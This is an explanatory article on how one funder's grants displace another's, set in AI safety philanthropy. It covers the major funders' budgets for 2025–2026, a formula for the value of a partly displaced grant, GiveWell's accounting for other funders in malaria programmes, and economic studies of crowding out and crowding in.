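# Funging: how funders of AI safety research displace each other's money

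## Who funds AI safety research and how one grant can displace another

In philanthropy, displacement happens when one funder's grant leads another funder to give less to the same grantee. Donors also call it "funging", from "fungible", because one funder's money can replace another's. This makes it harder to judge what a grant achieved, because the project may end up with no more money than it would have had anyway, while the second funder has more to spend elsewhere. Charity evaluators and economists developed much of the theory outside AI. Displacement is directly relevant to AI safety research, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because a few funders supply most of the field's philanthropic money.

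### A small case and the terms it needs

Suppose a lab needs $100,000 for a year of research, and funder B would pay the full amount. Before B decides, funder A gives the lab $50,000. B then pays only the remaining $50,000.

The lab now has $100,000, as much as it would have had if A had given nothing. A has spent $50,000, and B has kept $50,000 that it would otherwise have given to the lab. In effect, A has given B $50,000 to spend as B chooses.

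The displacement rate, written *d*, is the fraction of each granted dollar that other funders offset by giving less. In this case B cut its grant by $50,000 in response to A's $50,000, so *d* = 1. If B had paid $70,000, the lab would have received $120,000 in total and *d* would have been 0.6, because B would have given 60 cents less for every dollar A gave.

The rate can also be negative. Suppose B had doubts about the lab and planned to give only $20,000, but A's $50,000 grant reassured B enough to give $50,000. A's grant then brought the lab an extra $30,000 from B, so *d* = −0.6. This is crowding in, which fundraisers often call leverage.

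How much one grant displaces another depends largely on the lab's room for more funding, meaning the additional amount it can use well. The lab initially had room for $100,000. A's grant cut that to $50,000, and B reduced its grant to match. If the lab could have hired a second researcher with another $50,000, B might still have given its full $100,000, and A's money would then have paid for that researcher.

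Each funder has its own standard for whether a lab can use more money well. This standard is its funding bar, the value per dollar below which it declines to give. The lab's first $100,000 clears B's bar, but the next $20,000 might go on equipment that would sit idle most of the year, and B would decline to fund it. A funder with a lower bar would see room for more funding in the same lab, so two funders can disagree about whether a lab is fully funded even when they agree on all the facts about it.

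B's next-best use is whatever B does with the $50,000 that A's grant freed. B might fund another lab, save the money, or move it to a different cause. That choice determines the counterfactual value of A's grant, which is the value of the world with the grant minus its value without it. The first lab's research happens either way, so the difference depends only on how B uses the freed $50,000. If B spends it on a second lab nearly as good as the first, A has achieved nearly as much as if the grant had added $50,000 to the first lab's budget, but A has achieved much less if B holds the money for a decade. A fully displaced grant can therefore still have value. The general formula weights the grantee's gain and the next-best use according to *d*.

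### The funders in late 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, lists thirteen funders with their giving in 2025 and expected giving in 2026. Manifund is also a funder and runs an open platform where projects post proposals in public. Eight of the thirteen funders appear below.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 2025 from public grant lists, which omit some grants; 2026 from its own plans |
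| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no public list of its AI grants by November 1 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 2026 is a target from hiring materials that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 2026 is an upper limit and covers its other causes too |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | 2026 is the main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | First round only; includes about $2M from the LTFF |
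| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | $1.2M | $4M | Closed in August 2026; about $2M of the 2026 figure also appears under Lightcone Commons |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2026 extrapolated from ten months; includes grants that another fund routes through the platform |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also funds work on animal welfare.

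SFF distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and, since 2026, from Moskovitz. It uses the S-process, a grant round in which evaluators and funders state how much they value each additional dollar to each project, and software computes the grants from those valuations. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, runs a similar process open to any funder. The LTFF made small grants to individuals and new projects. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million of the LTFF's remaining money.

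Coefficient Giving's own totals cover a different set of grants. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The organisation expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August.

Manifund's list counts some dollars twice. One example is the LTFF's contribution to Lightcone Commons. Another is the $2.77 million that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund with its own row in the full bulletin, sent through Manifund's platform in the first ten months of 2026. Coefficient Giving also gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants and has its own row. Longview's figure could overlap with others too, since the donors it advises may give through funds on the list.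 Manifund thinks these repeats should not substantially change the overall picture, and the known ones are small compared with Coefficient Giving's billion.

For displacement, it matters more that one donor funds several rows of the table than that some dollars are counted twice. Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving through Good Ventures, and also provides $29.03 million of SFF's 2026 main round, compared with Tallinn's $34.10 million. The post that launched the new platform, *Lightcone Commons*, tentatively listed about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million from Tallinn, with Tallinn's money conditional on other funders putting in $10 million. An outside donor who pays for something the Lightcone round would otherwise have funded may therefore free money for someone who also funds two other rows of the table.

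### How concentrated the money is

The bulletin's thirteen rows add up to about $566 million for 2025, with no figure for two of the funders (the Astralis Foundation and the GTR AI Safety Fund), and about $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. A good deal of that drop comes from the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, an estimate of grants that nobody outside the Foundation can yet check. Without that row, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share would be 62%. "About half" is a fair summary of its share for 2026, but it depends on the least certain large number in the table.

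Coefficient Giving directs money from several donors, though most of it comes from Good Ventures. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Over $200 million of that came from other donors, more than double the previous year's amount.

Funding has grown much faster than the number of people providing it. The July edition of *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) noted that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had long been in the field. Newcomers have arrived since, including the German investor Jan Beckers, who in September committed €50 million over three to seven years through the GTR AI Safety Fund, or perhaps €7–17 million a year.

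A much larger change may come from the stock market. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and tied it to two companies going public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, noted in late November that Anthropic had since gone public. Chen, who founded Manifund, also suspects that the wealth of Tallinn and Moskovitz is heavily exposed to AI. If so, a crash in AI shares would shrink several funders' budgets at once, and a lab that lost one funder could not count on the others to replace the money.

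### Government and company money

Public agencies and AI companies also pay for safety research, often with narrower rules about who may receive the money. AI Forge, a programme of the US agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, is offering university-led projects about $1.5 million each for a year. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. In October 2026 NVIDIA committed five years of computing power, which it valued at $250 million, to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents.

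A gift of computing power can displace cash. If B had budgeted $30,000 for a lab's computing and a company provides it for free, B can cut its grant by $30,000 without changing the lab's research plan.

Some funds also combine company and philanthropic money. The AI Safety Fund, worth over $10 million, drew on Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and on philanthropic partners including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum, an industry body founded by those four companies, has managed the fund since 2025. The fund now appears to be winding down.

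### Why displacement is likely in this field

Funder A's grant can displace funder B's money only if B was willing to fund the same project and learns of A's grant before deciding how much to give. AI safety funders often meet both conditions.

The funders' interests overlap. FAR.AI, a safety research institute, reported over $30 million in commitments during 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. The principal supporters were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn had both contributed to the AI Safety Fund, so each had two routes to FAR.AI. The list shows that when one funder considers an established lab, several others might plausibly fund it instead. It does not show that any of the five gave less because of the others. FAR.AI was expanding and may have had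 room for all of them, or one funder's commitment may have encouraged the next.

Funders sometimes choose projects together. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, is running a call for proposals of around $10 million with Macroscopic, as its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) describes. Funders can also share their evaluations with other donors. After a $34.92 million round in 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists its evaluators' recommendations for grants beyond the level that Tallinn had funded. A donor who follows such a list is unlikely to displace Tallinn's money in that round, because Tallinn had already decided how much to give. But a grantee that enters the next round with more money may seem to need less.

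Grantees also often send the same request to many funders. Lightcone Commons says that getting funded often means applying to dozens of them one by one, and it offers a shared platform as a remedy. Its *Apply for funding* page explains that applications are visible by default to the funders and evaluators on the platform, which also imports applications from Manifund and the LTFF. Shared applications save grantees work, but they also let each funder see who else might pay. Lightcone Commons acknowledges the temptation to let others pay first, since in nonprofit funding "everyone wants to be last".

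One Lightcone rule makes displacement part of the process. The platform gives selected "direct grantors" a budget for immediate grants, then reimburses them from the first money that the next round allocates to the same project. If a direct grantor sends a project $20,000 in October and the December round allocates it $60,000, the first $20,000 of that goes back to the direct grantor's budget and the project receives the other $40,000. The project ends up with $60,000 in total, as it would have without the early grant, but gets the first $20,000 two months sooner.

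Displacement is even more likely because one organisation, Coefficient Giving, gives about half the money. A donor who picks a well-regarded project has a good chance of picking one that Coefficient Giving would have funded. The value of the donor's grant then depends on what Coefficient Giving funds instead, which may not be AI safety research, since AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports.

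These funders' priorities overlap only partly. Tallinn's include ways to restrict AI, such as datacenter certifications and off-switches. Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research, and Astralis on Asia and Europe. BlueDot makes grants of up to $20,000, in five days on average, for work that a large foundation might never consider. When a project appeals to only one of these funders, that funder's grant doesn't displace anyone else's money.

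Outside donors often cannot tell which situation they are in. When Manifund compiled its November bulletin, Coefficient Giving's two relevant public lists showed about $287 million of grants for 2026. Coefficient Giving says it committed more than that in August alone. The lists omitted a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a safety lab. A donor who searched those lists in October and found no 2026 grant to Redwood could have concluded that the lab was short of money.

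## Calculating what a grant is worth when it displaces other money

Suppose funder A gives a lab one dollar, and funder B responds by giving the lab *d* dollars less. The lab's budget rises by 1 − *d* dollars, and B has *d* dollars left for its next-best use. If A thinks a marginal dollar is worth *v* at the lab and *w* in B's next-best use, then:

value of A's dollar = (1 − *d*)*v* + *dw*

Both *v* and *w* are A's own judgements. If A thinks B's next-best use of the money does little good, A should use a low *w*, even if B thinks highly of that use.

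The units are arbitrary, since A only needs to compare one grant with another. Say *v* is 10 and *w* is 6. If *d* is 0.5, half of A's dollar adds to the lab's budget, which is worth 5. The other half frees B's money, which is worth 3, so the dollar is worth 8. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, keeping *v* at 10.

| Displacement rate | *w* = 1 | *w* = 6 | *w* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
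| *d* = −0.5 (crowding in) | 14.5 | 12 | 9 |
| *d* = 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| *d* = 0.2 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 10.4 |
| *d* = 0.5 | 5.5 | 8 | 11 |
| *d* = 0.8 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| *d* = 1 | 1 | 6 | 12 |

Displacement lowers the value of A's dollar most when B's next-best use of the money is worth little. At *d* = 0.5, lowering *w* from 6 to 1 lowers the value of A's dollar from 8 to 5.5. But if A thinks B's next-best use is better than the lab and sets *w* at 12, the dollar is worth 11, more than it would be worth with no displacement. That could happen if B is better than A at finding promising labs.

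With crowding in, A's dollar brings the lab another 50 cents from B, so the lab gains $1.50, worth 15. A then subtracts the 3 units that B's 50 cents would have produced elsewhere, which leaves 12. If B would otherwise have spent the 50 cents on something worth 12 per dollar, A subtracts 6 instead, which leaves 9. A would then have done better not to attract B's money, because its own dollar is worth 10 at the lab.

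The formula can also be written as *v* − *d*(*v* − *w*). Displacement lowers the value of A's grant by *d*(*v* − *w*) per dollar, which is zero if A values B's next-best use of the money as highly as funding the lab.

This is why funders with identical values and information don't need to care which of them pays. Suppose A and B agree about every project, B would fully fund the lab, and the best project that neither can yet afford is worth 6 per dollar. If A pays for the lab, B spends its freed dollar on that project, and if B pays, A does the same. The same projects get the same money either way. A's dollar is worth 6 rather than 10, but A couldn't have gotten more than 6 by spending it differently.

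When several funders respond to a grant, each has its own rate and next-best use. If A gives a dollar, B might give 30 cents less and spend it on something worth 6 per dollar, while C gives 20 cents less and spends it on something worth 1 per dollar. The lab gains 50 cents, which is worth 5, so A's dollar is worth 5 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 7. For a large grant, *v* should be the average value of the dollars the grant adds to the lab's budget, because the last dollar usually does less good than the first.

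### GiveWell's three ways of counting

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations to global health programmes, has twice changed how it counts other funders' money since 2011. It explains the three methods with an imaginary charity that spends $5,000 on magic pills. This leads the government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. Without the pills, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives.

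- In 2011 GiveWell counted every payer's costs. The programme costs $10,000 and saves 1,000 lives, or $10 a life.
- From 2014 to 2016 it discounted other payers' costs according to what their money would otherwise have done. The government's alternative is half as effective as the pills, so half of its $5,000 counts. The cost is $7,500, or $7.50 a life.
- Since the end of 2017 it has counted only the charity's $5,000 as a cost, and subtracted the 250 forgone lives from the benefit. That leaves 750 lives, at about $6.67 each.

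The current method gives the same result as the formula. The charity's dollar brings in a dollar from the government, so *d* = −1. A dollar saves 0.1 lives in the pill programme and 0.05 in the government's alternative. The charity's dollar is therefore worth 2 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.15 lives, or $6.67 per life saved.

The choice of method can change what a donor funds. Suppose the charity could instead spend its $5,000 on vaccines that save a life for every $7, or about 714 lives. Both older methods favour the vaccines, because they put the cost of the pills at $7.50 or $10 per life. But the vaccines and the government's usual spending would together save 964 lives, while the pills would save 1,000.

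The example assumes that the charity caused the government to pay, but a real evaluator may see only that each paid half. If the government would otherwise have paid for all the pills itself, the charity's $5,000 freed $5,000 of government money, which went on to save 250 lives at $20 each. The same accounts are therefore consistent with a true cost of either $6.67 or $20 a life. If both explanations are equally likely, each dollar from the charity saves 0.1 lives on average, or $10 a life, which matches GiveWell's original method.

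GiveWell's *Leverage in charity* describes two charities where it was hard to tell which funder was influencing the other. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worms, received donated drugs and told donors that their money only had to cover delivery. The Against Malaria Foundation bought bednets and left its partners to find money for shipping and distribution, so those who paid for distribution got the nets free. Each payer could believe that its own money had attracted the other's. GiveWell warned donors to be most suspicious of the largest claims of leverage, because a funder who supposedly gives $9 in response to someone else's $1 might well have paid the remaining $1 too. It counted everyone's costs because it thought this would limit the damage from misreading such cases.

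The current method measures what one payer's decision changes. If the government made the same calculation for its own $5,000, it could count many of the same lives, so donors can't add the results together as shares of credit.

### GiveWell's estimates for real programmes

To use the current method, GiveWell has to guess how likely another funder is to pay and what that funder would otherwise do with the money. In 2018 it thought a marginal programme of seasonal malaria medicine had about a 70% chance of going unfunded without Malaria Consortium, which it recommended. A marginal bednet distribution had about a 40% chance of going unfunded without AMF, because more funders pay for nets. If any funder that stepped in would cover the full amount, these guesses imply expected displacement rates of 0.3 for the medicine and 0.6 for nets.

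Compared with counting all costs equally, the new method multiplied AMF's estimated cost-effectiveness by 0.8 and Malaria Consortium's by 0.98. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative's estimate doubled because governments and drug companies bore about 60% of its programmes' costs, and GiveWell expected that most of those resources would otherwise have gone to less valuable work. The estimate for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, did not change because it neither drew in much money from others nor seemed likely to displace any.

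GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) sets out the calculation for Burkina Faso, where the programme gives young children monthly courses of medicine during the malaria season. GiveWell valued a dollar spent on the medicine at 0.105 units. It thought there was a 50% chance that, if it didn't pay, either the Global Fund (an international health fund) or the US President's Malaria Initiative would. It valued a dollar spent on those funders' next-best use at 0.015 units. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 0.015 = 0.06 units, which is 43% less than 0.105 and matches the reduction GiveWell applied.

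GiveWell made a separate deduction for crowding in. Each $1 million that Malaria Consortium spent also drew about $118,000 of staff time and other resources from the government. GiveWell thought these would otherwise have done about a twentieth as much good, so taking them from other work lowered the estimate by 0.3%.

GiveWell estimated *w* partly from data on how the Global Fund had used reallocated money in 2017–2019. GiveWell valued the fund's HIV spending at 1.1 times as much as giving people cash, its tuberculosis spending at 3.2 times, and its malaria programmes at between 0.5 and 13.6 times. It then weighted each value by how likely the fund was to spend freed money on that work, which gave an average of about 4.6.

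There was less evidence for the 50% chance of replacement. Burkina Faso's programme had been fully funded since at least 2019, and the Global Fund had once moved money to support it, which suggested that someone would fill a gap. But the Global Fund's malaria budget was levelling off while needs were growing. GiveWell put a middle range of 23% to 64% around its 43% reduction, based on how uncertain its staff felt. Varying only the reduction within that range makes the programme between 11 and 24 times as effective as cash, with a best guess of 18.

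Estimates also vary widely by place. According to GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024), the chance that another large malaria funder would step in was 20% in Sokoto, a Nigerian state, and 65% in Togo. GiveWell rated the medicine at about 30 times cash in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo. Because the freed money is worth about a seventh as much as money spent on the medicine, displacement removes about 17% of the value in Sokoto and 56% in Togo. This difference in displacement would lower the rating from 30 to about 16, so other differences between the two places must account for the rest of the drop to 11.

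Adjustments for bednet programmes vary as much. GiveWell's *Center for Global Development — Research on why other funders don't fund opportunities* (2024) cites a 32% reduction for displacement in Uganda, with a middle range of 14% to 58%. In Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, GiveWell saw a 5% chance that another funder would pay for a campaign, and reduced its estimate by 4%.

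GiveWell still makes this kind of estimate for each grant. In May 2026 it approved its largest grant so far, $276 million to AMF. The grant buys 92 million nets, but GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) estimates that it will increase the number distributed by only about 46 million. GiveWell expects the Global Fund, which would otherwise have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets, to spend the same amount on delivery alone. The grant comes to $3 per net bought, but GiveWell estimates that each additional net costs about $6.

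In that case *d* is about zero if measured in dollars, because the Global Fund's total stays the same. The grant still replaces some nets that the Global Fund would have bought. The same thing could happen at a research lab if A pays for computing that B had planned to cover, and B puts its money into salaries instead. The lab's budget rises by the full amount of A's grant, but the grant has added salaries rather than computing, so *v* should be the value of the salaries.

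GiveWell has found these estimates hard to improve. When a reader asked why the chances were 20% and 65%, GiveWell staff called these figures "necessarily subjective guesses". In 2024 GiveWell paid the Center for Global Development, a think tank, $197,000 to interview governments and large funders about why they leave these gaps open. In December 2025, GiveWell rated its progress on understanding its effect on other funders at 5 out of 10 in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*. It had postponed a plan to check whether anyone else had paid for campaigns it nearly funded, partly because cuts to US aid were changing how other funders behaved.

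Some of GiveWell's recent grants have terms that limit displacement. If US aid money returns before a campaign begins, the charity gives back whatever it has not used. GiveWell can therefore rely less on predicting whether the aid will return.

### Treating funders as one agent with a shared bar

GiveWell estimates *w* separately for different funders. *Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022) uses a simpler model. Flynn-Do wrote the paper for Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. In the model, funders all want to do as much good as possible and agree on the value of every project, so they act as one agent with a single budget and fund the best projects first until the money runs out. The shared bar, *B*, is the value per dollar of the best project they have not funded.

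Suppose the community planned to give a lab $100,000, but an outsider gives it $40,000 first. The community now gives the lab $60,000 and moves the other $40,000 to the best unfunded project. The outsider's gift is therefore worth $40,000 × *B*, however good the lab is. In the formula, *d* = 1 and *w* = *B*, so *v* drops out.

If *B* is 6, a gift to a project worth 10 per dollar is worth only 6 per dollar, and so is a gift to a project worth 50. A gift to a project worth 4 is worth the full 4, because the community would not have funded it. In this model, an outsider's gift is worth at most as much per dollar as the community's marginal grant.

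The model is useful for judging charities that raise money for other charities, which was its original purpose. If a fundraising charity brings in $1.50 from outside the community for each dollar it spends, and the money raised goes to projects above the bar, then each dollar spent is worth 1.5*B*. Flynn-Do doesn't have to value every recipient separately. If the recipients are below the bar, for example if a dollar given to them is worth half of *B*, the charity has to raise at least $2 for each dollar it spends to be worth funding.

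In Flynn-Do's appendix, each project's value per dollar falls smoothly as it receives more money. A community that spends its budget well would then fund each project until another dollar to that project was worth about *B*. For a small gift, *v* and *w* would both be close to *B*, so *d* would hardly matter. But research labs often need money in larger steps. Half a salary may achieve little if the lab can't hire anyone without the other half, so a gift that completes the salary may be worth much more than *B* per dollar.

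The model's assumption of agreement is doubtful even for two funders that work closely together. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how Coefficient Giving, which also supports global health, chose its contribution. Coefficient Giving expected $175 million to bring GiveWell's bar roughly level with its own, much as one agent would divide a shared budget. To compare the bars, the two organisations had assessed samples of each other's grants. Coefficient Giving's estimates were on average 1.11 times GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, but roughly 3 times GiveWell's for its own grants, which included more risky work on policy and research.

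Coefficient Giving gave the two sides' views equal weight and used a conversion factor of 1.6. A donor who shares GiveWell's scepticism might not accept that compromise, and might assign a value of 2 to a risky project that Coefficient Giving values at 6. If Coefficient Giving would spend a freed dollar on that project, a fully displaced gift would be worth 2 to the donor. The size of the disagreement is uncertain, since a similar exercise in 2022, with different researchers and a different set of Coefficient Giving's grants, found a factor of only 1.27. But the gap was widest for policy and research grants, and most AI safety grants fall into those categories.

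The model also assumes that every funder knows about every project. Flynn-Do accepts that some opportunities are confidential and that others are open only to certain funders, so in practice a project needs to appeal to just one funder to get money. An outside donor can therefore do better than *B* by finding an excellent researcher whom no large funder has heard of. The gift displaces no other money, so it is worth the researcher's full *v*.

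Funders don't always cut their grants by a dollar for each dollar someone else gives. Flynn-Do notes that some dislike paying for an organisation's whole budget, so a gift from elsewhere can lead them to give more. A small organisation with enough early funding may also grow and be able to use more money. In other cases a funder may not notice or react to the outside gift, and the project ends up with more than it can use. Displacement is then zero, but the gift is still worth little because *v* is low.

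The shared bar is therefore a reasonable starting point for *w* when the giver and the displaced funder have similar views, but it is a poor way to estimate *d* because the model assumes the community responds fully.

### Estimating the inputs for a research grant

GiveWell could draw on several years of malaria campaigns in the same country and on data on how the Global Fund reallocates money. It could also compare programmes by the deaths they prevent. An AI safety funder usually has one application from one lab, and it may take years to learn whether the research was useful.

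To estimate *d*, A has to predict what B would have done if A had given nothing. B may not have decided, or may have reasons to keep its plans private. *d* also depends on the lab, which might respond to A's grant by asking B for less, or by hiring someone and asking B for more. GiveWell found the first response in global health, where national malaria programmes subtracted the money they expected through Malaria Consortium from their applications to the Global Fund. GiveWell raised its estimate of displacement to allow for such longer-term effects, but called the size of the change a very uncertain guess. A research grant could likewise look fully additional in its first year and displace money in the second.

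The labs that A values most are also likely to attract other funders. If A moves its grant from an obscure lab with *v* = 8 and *d* = 0.1 to a well-known one with *v* = 10 and *d* = 0.8, and *w* is 6 in both cases, the value of A's dollar falls from 7.8 to 6.8, so the obscure lab is the better choice for A even though its research is less valuable.

Estimating *w* is harder still when B supports several causes or might save the money. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent* considers a large funder that spends its capital gradually and would fill a project's budget this year. A small donor's gift leaves that funder with more to spend later. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, arrives before the funder has spent everything, some of the freed money never gets used. In the model, money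 left at that point does no good.

Suppose the large funder plans to spend its capital evenly over 20 years on projects as good as the lab, and AGI arrives in five years. It will have spent a quarter of its capital by then, so with *v* = 10, *w* is 2.5. If it planned to spend everything evenly over eight years instead, *w* would be 6.25. Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest donor, may be moving towards the faster pace. Coefficient Giving reported in December 2025 that Good Ventures generally wanted to speed up its giving, although its available assets had also grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023. A donor who thinks safety research will still be useful after AGI arrives should use a higher *w* than this model gives.

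Uncertainty about *d* matters less when *w* is close to *v*. If A cannot tell whether *d* is 0.2 or 0.8, its dollar is worth between 6.8 and 9.2 when *w* is 6, but between 2.8 and 8.2 when *w* is 1. GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps in Guinea, Mali, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Togo* (2025) describes grants that might have displaced government money for malaria prevention. GiveWell thought governments were more likely to put their money into other gaps, such as malaria treatment. It had no strong view on which use was better, so a more precise estimate of *d* would have changed little.

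Uncertainty about *w*, by contrast, matters more as *d* grows. If *w* could be anything from 1 to 12, A's dollar is worth between 8.2 and 10.4 at *d* = 0.2, but between 2.8 and 11.6 at *d* = 0.8. A donor considering a lab that other funders would probably support therefore has good reason to find out what those funders would do with their money instead.

A can also work out how much displacement it could tolerate. Suppose A's next-best grant is worth 7 per dollar. With *v* = 10 and *w* = 6, funding the lab is better if *d* is below 0.75. With *w* = 1, *d* has to be below one third. If A values B's next-best use at more than 7, funding the lab is better even if B's money would have covered the whole grant.

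Using an average for each input can mislead A when *d* and *w* are related. Suppose the funder most likely to respond is equally likely to be either of two foundations. One follows the field closely and would cut its grant by 80 cents for each dollar A gives, but would save most of that money, so *w* is 2. The other would cut its grant by only 20 cents and spend the money well, so *w* is 10. The averages are *d* = 0.5 and *w* = 6, which give a value of 8. But A's dollar is worth 3.6 in the first case and 10 in the second, so its expected value is 6.8. If A's next-best grant is worth 7, using the averages would lead A to choose the wrong grant.

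## Evidence on how much money is displaced

No published study appears to have measured a displacement rate among AI safety funders. The nearest measurements come from economists who study ordinary charities and academic science, and from GiveWell's work on malaria. Their results range from crowding in, where funding attracts more money from others, to displacement of nearly every dollar. Few of these studies examine how one foundation responds to another.

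### Why one gift might fully offset another

Economists first modeled donors who care how much a charity has to spend but not who paid. In 1983, Peter Warr showed that moving income from one such donor to another leaves the charity's total unchanged, provided both go on giving. In 1986, Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed that this result holds as long as no donor loses more income than they were giving.

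The same reasoning covers government grants. Suppose a donor gives a charity $500 a year, and the government then taxes the donor $100 and gives that money to the charity. The donor can leave both themselves and the charity with as much money as before by cutting the gift to $400, so *d* = 1.

A grant from funder A to a lab is slightly different, because nobody taxes funder B to pay for it. B is in the same position as if it had become richer by the amount of A's grant. If B would put a share *m* of any extra wealth into the lab, the lab's total rises by *m* for each dollar A gives, and so:

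*d* = 1 − *m*

A foundation with many grantees might put only 5 cents of an extra dollar into any one lab, which makes *d* 0.95. The formula no longer applies once B has cut its grant to zero. If B had planned to give $20,000 and A gives $50,000, B can withdraw at most $20,000, so *d* cannot exceed 0.4.

James Andreoni argued around 1990 that real donors also get a "warm glow" from their own giving, which they can't get from someone else's gift. Such a donor might cut a $500 gift to $450 after the $100 tax, so *d* would be 0.5. A later review, *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni 2019), added pride and public image to the motives that lead donors to cut their gifts by less. Professional grantmakers may feel less warm glow than individuals, in which case the older theory would describe them better.

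Donors also need time to notice what others are doing. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), Ali, an economist, suggested that people might take a couple of years to realise that a large funder was offsetting their gifts, so a study that follows donors for only a year could miss much of their response.

### Government grants and private donations

Displacement among charities is hard to measure because some events prompt every kind of funder to give at the same time. After a natural disaster, both the government and private donors give more to the Red Cross, so one's giving can seem to attract the other's, even if each would have given more without the other. Abigail Payne allowed for this problem in a 1998 study of US charities and estimated that private giving fell by about 50 cents for each dollar of government grants.

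Andreoni and Payne later used a panel of more than 8,000 US charities and estimated that each dollar of grants displaced about 75 cents of donations. Andreoni's review attributes about 53 of those 75 cents (70%) to charities doing less fundraising after they received a grant. That share depends on which charities are in the sample. In some samples, donors' own response to a grant was to give slightly more, so reduced fundraising accounted for more than the whole fall in donations.

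Andreoni explains that many charities set a target for the year and more or less stop asking when they reach it, even if another dollar spent on fundraising would bring in more than a dollar. Watchdogs that rate charities on their fundraising costs may encourage this. An AI safety lab could similarly take funder A's grant and never apply to funder B, which would displace B's money even if B never heard about A's grant.

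Andreoni and Payne's *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada* uses donation records to separate gifts by source. Displacement was close to 100% overall, and Andreoni attributes 64% of it to changes in fundraising. People who gave directly did not cut back, and may have given more because they took the grant as a sign of quality. The lost money had come partly from fundraising events such as gala dinners and partly from other charities. The drop in giving by other charities is the closest these studies come to showing one grantmaker giving less because another gave.

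In a 2013 version of the Canadian paper, Andreoni and Payne estimate that charities as a group might have lost about one third of the measured displacement. The rest presumably stayed with charities in some form, for instance when a charity stopped supporting one organisation and supported another. If so, most of the displaced money went to other charitable work.

Grants can also attract money from other donors, particularly when a project has large fixed costs. If a charity needs $1 million for a building and no single donor can pay for it, each may give nothing because a half-funded building is useless. A large early grant removes that worry. According to Andreoni, fundraisers usually secure about 30% of the total from a few large donors before they announce such a campaign.

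The best evidence of crowding in comes from Britain. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied over 5,000 applications made between 2002 and 2005 for National Lottery grants of more than £60,000. Panels scored the applications and then met to choose the winners, so some charities won while others with similar scores did not. The researchers compared how the two groups' incomes changed.

Winning a grant raised a charity's total income well beyond the year of the award, most clearly for charities with incomes under £1 million. This shows only that *d* is below 1, since income could have risen by less than the grant. Andreoni thinks the data point to crowding in, and notes that applicants usually wanted money for a distinct new activity that extended their existing work.

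The lottery result may apply better to a young lab proposing a new project, and the American and Canadian results to an established lab with a fixed annual budget. But all three studies concern public money, and most of the donors in them are members of the public. AI safety labs depend on a few professional funders who read the same applications and can adjust their grants much more precisely than ordinary donors can.

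### Researchers who lose a grant

Funders have sometimes cited other funders' money as a reason to cut research grants. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA reduced its budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. The government gave rising corporate funding as one reason.

To learn how often researchers find money elsewhere, economists compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren did this in 2011 for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research. They found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over five years, and suggested that many of the unsuccessful applicants had moved to another source of funding.

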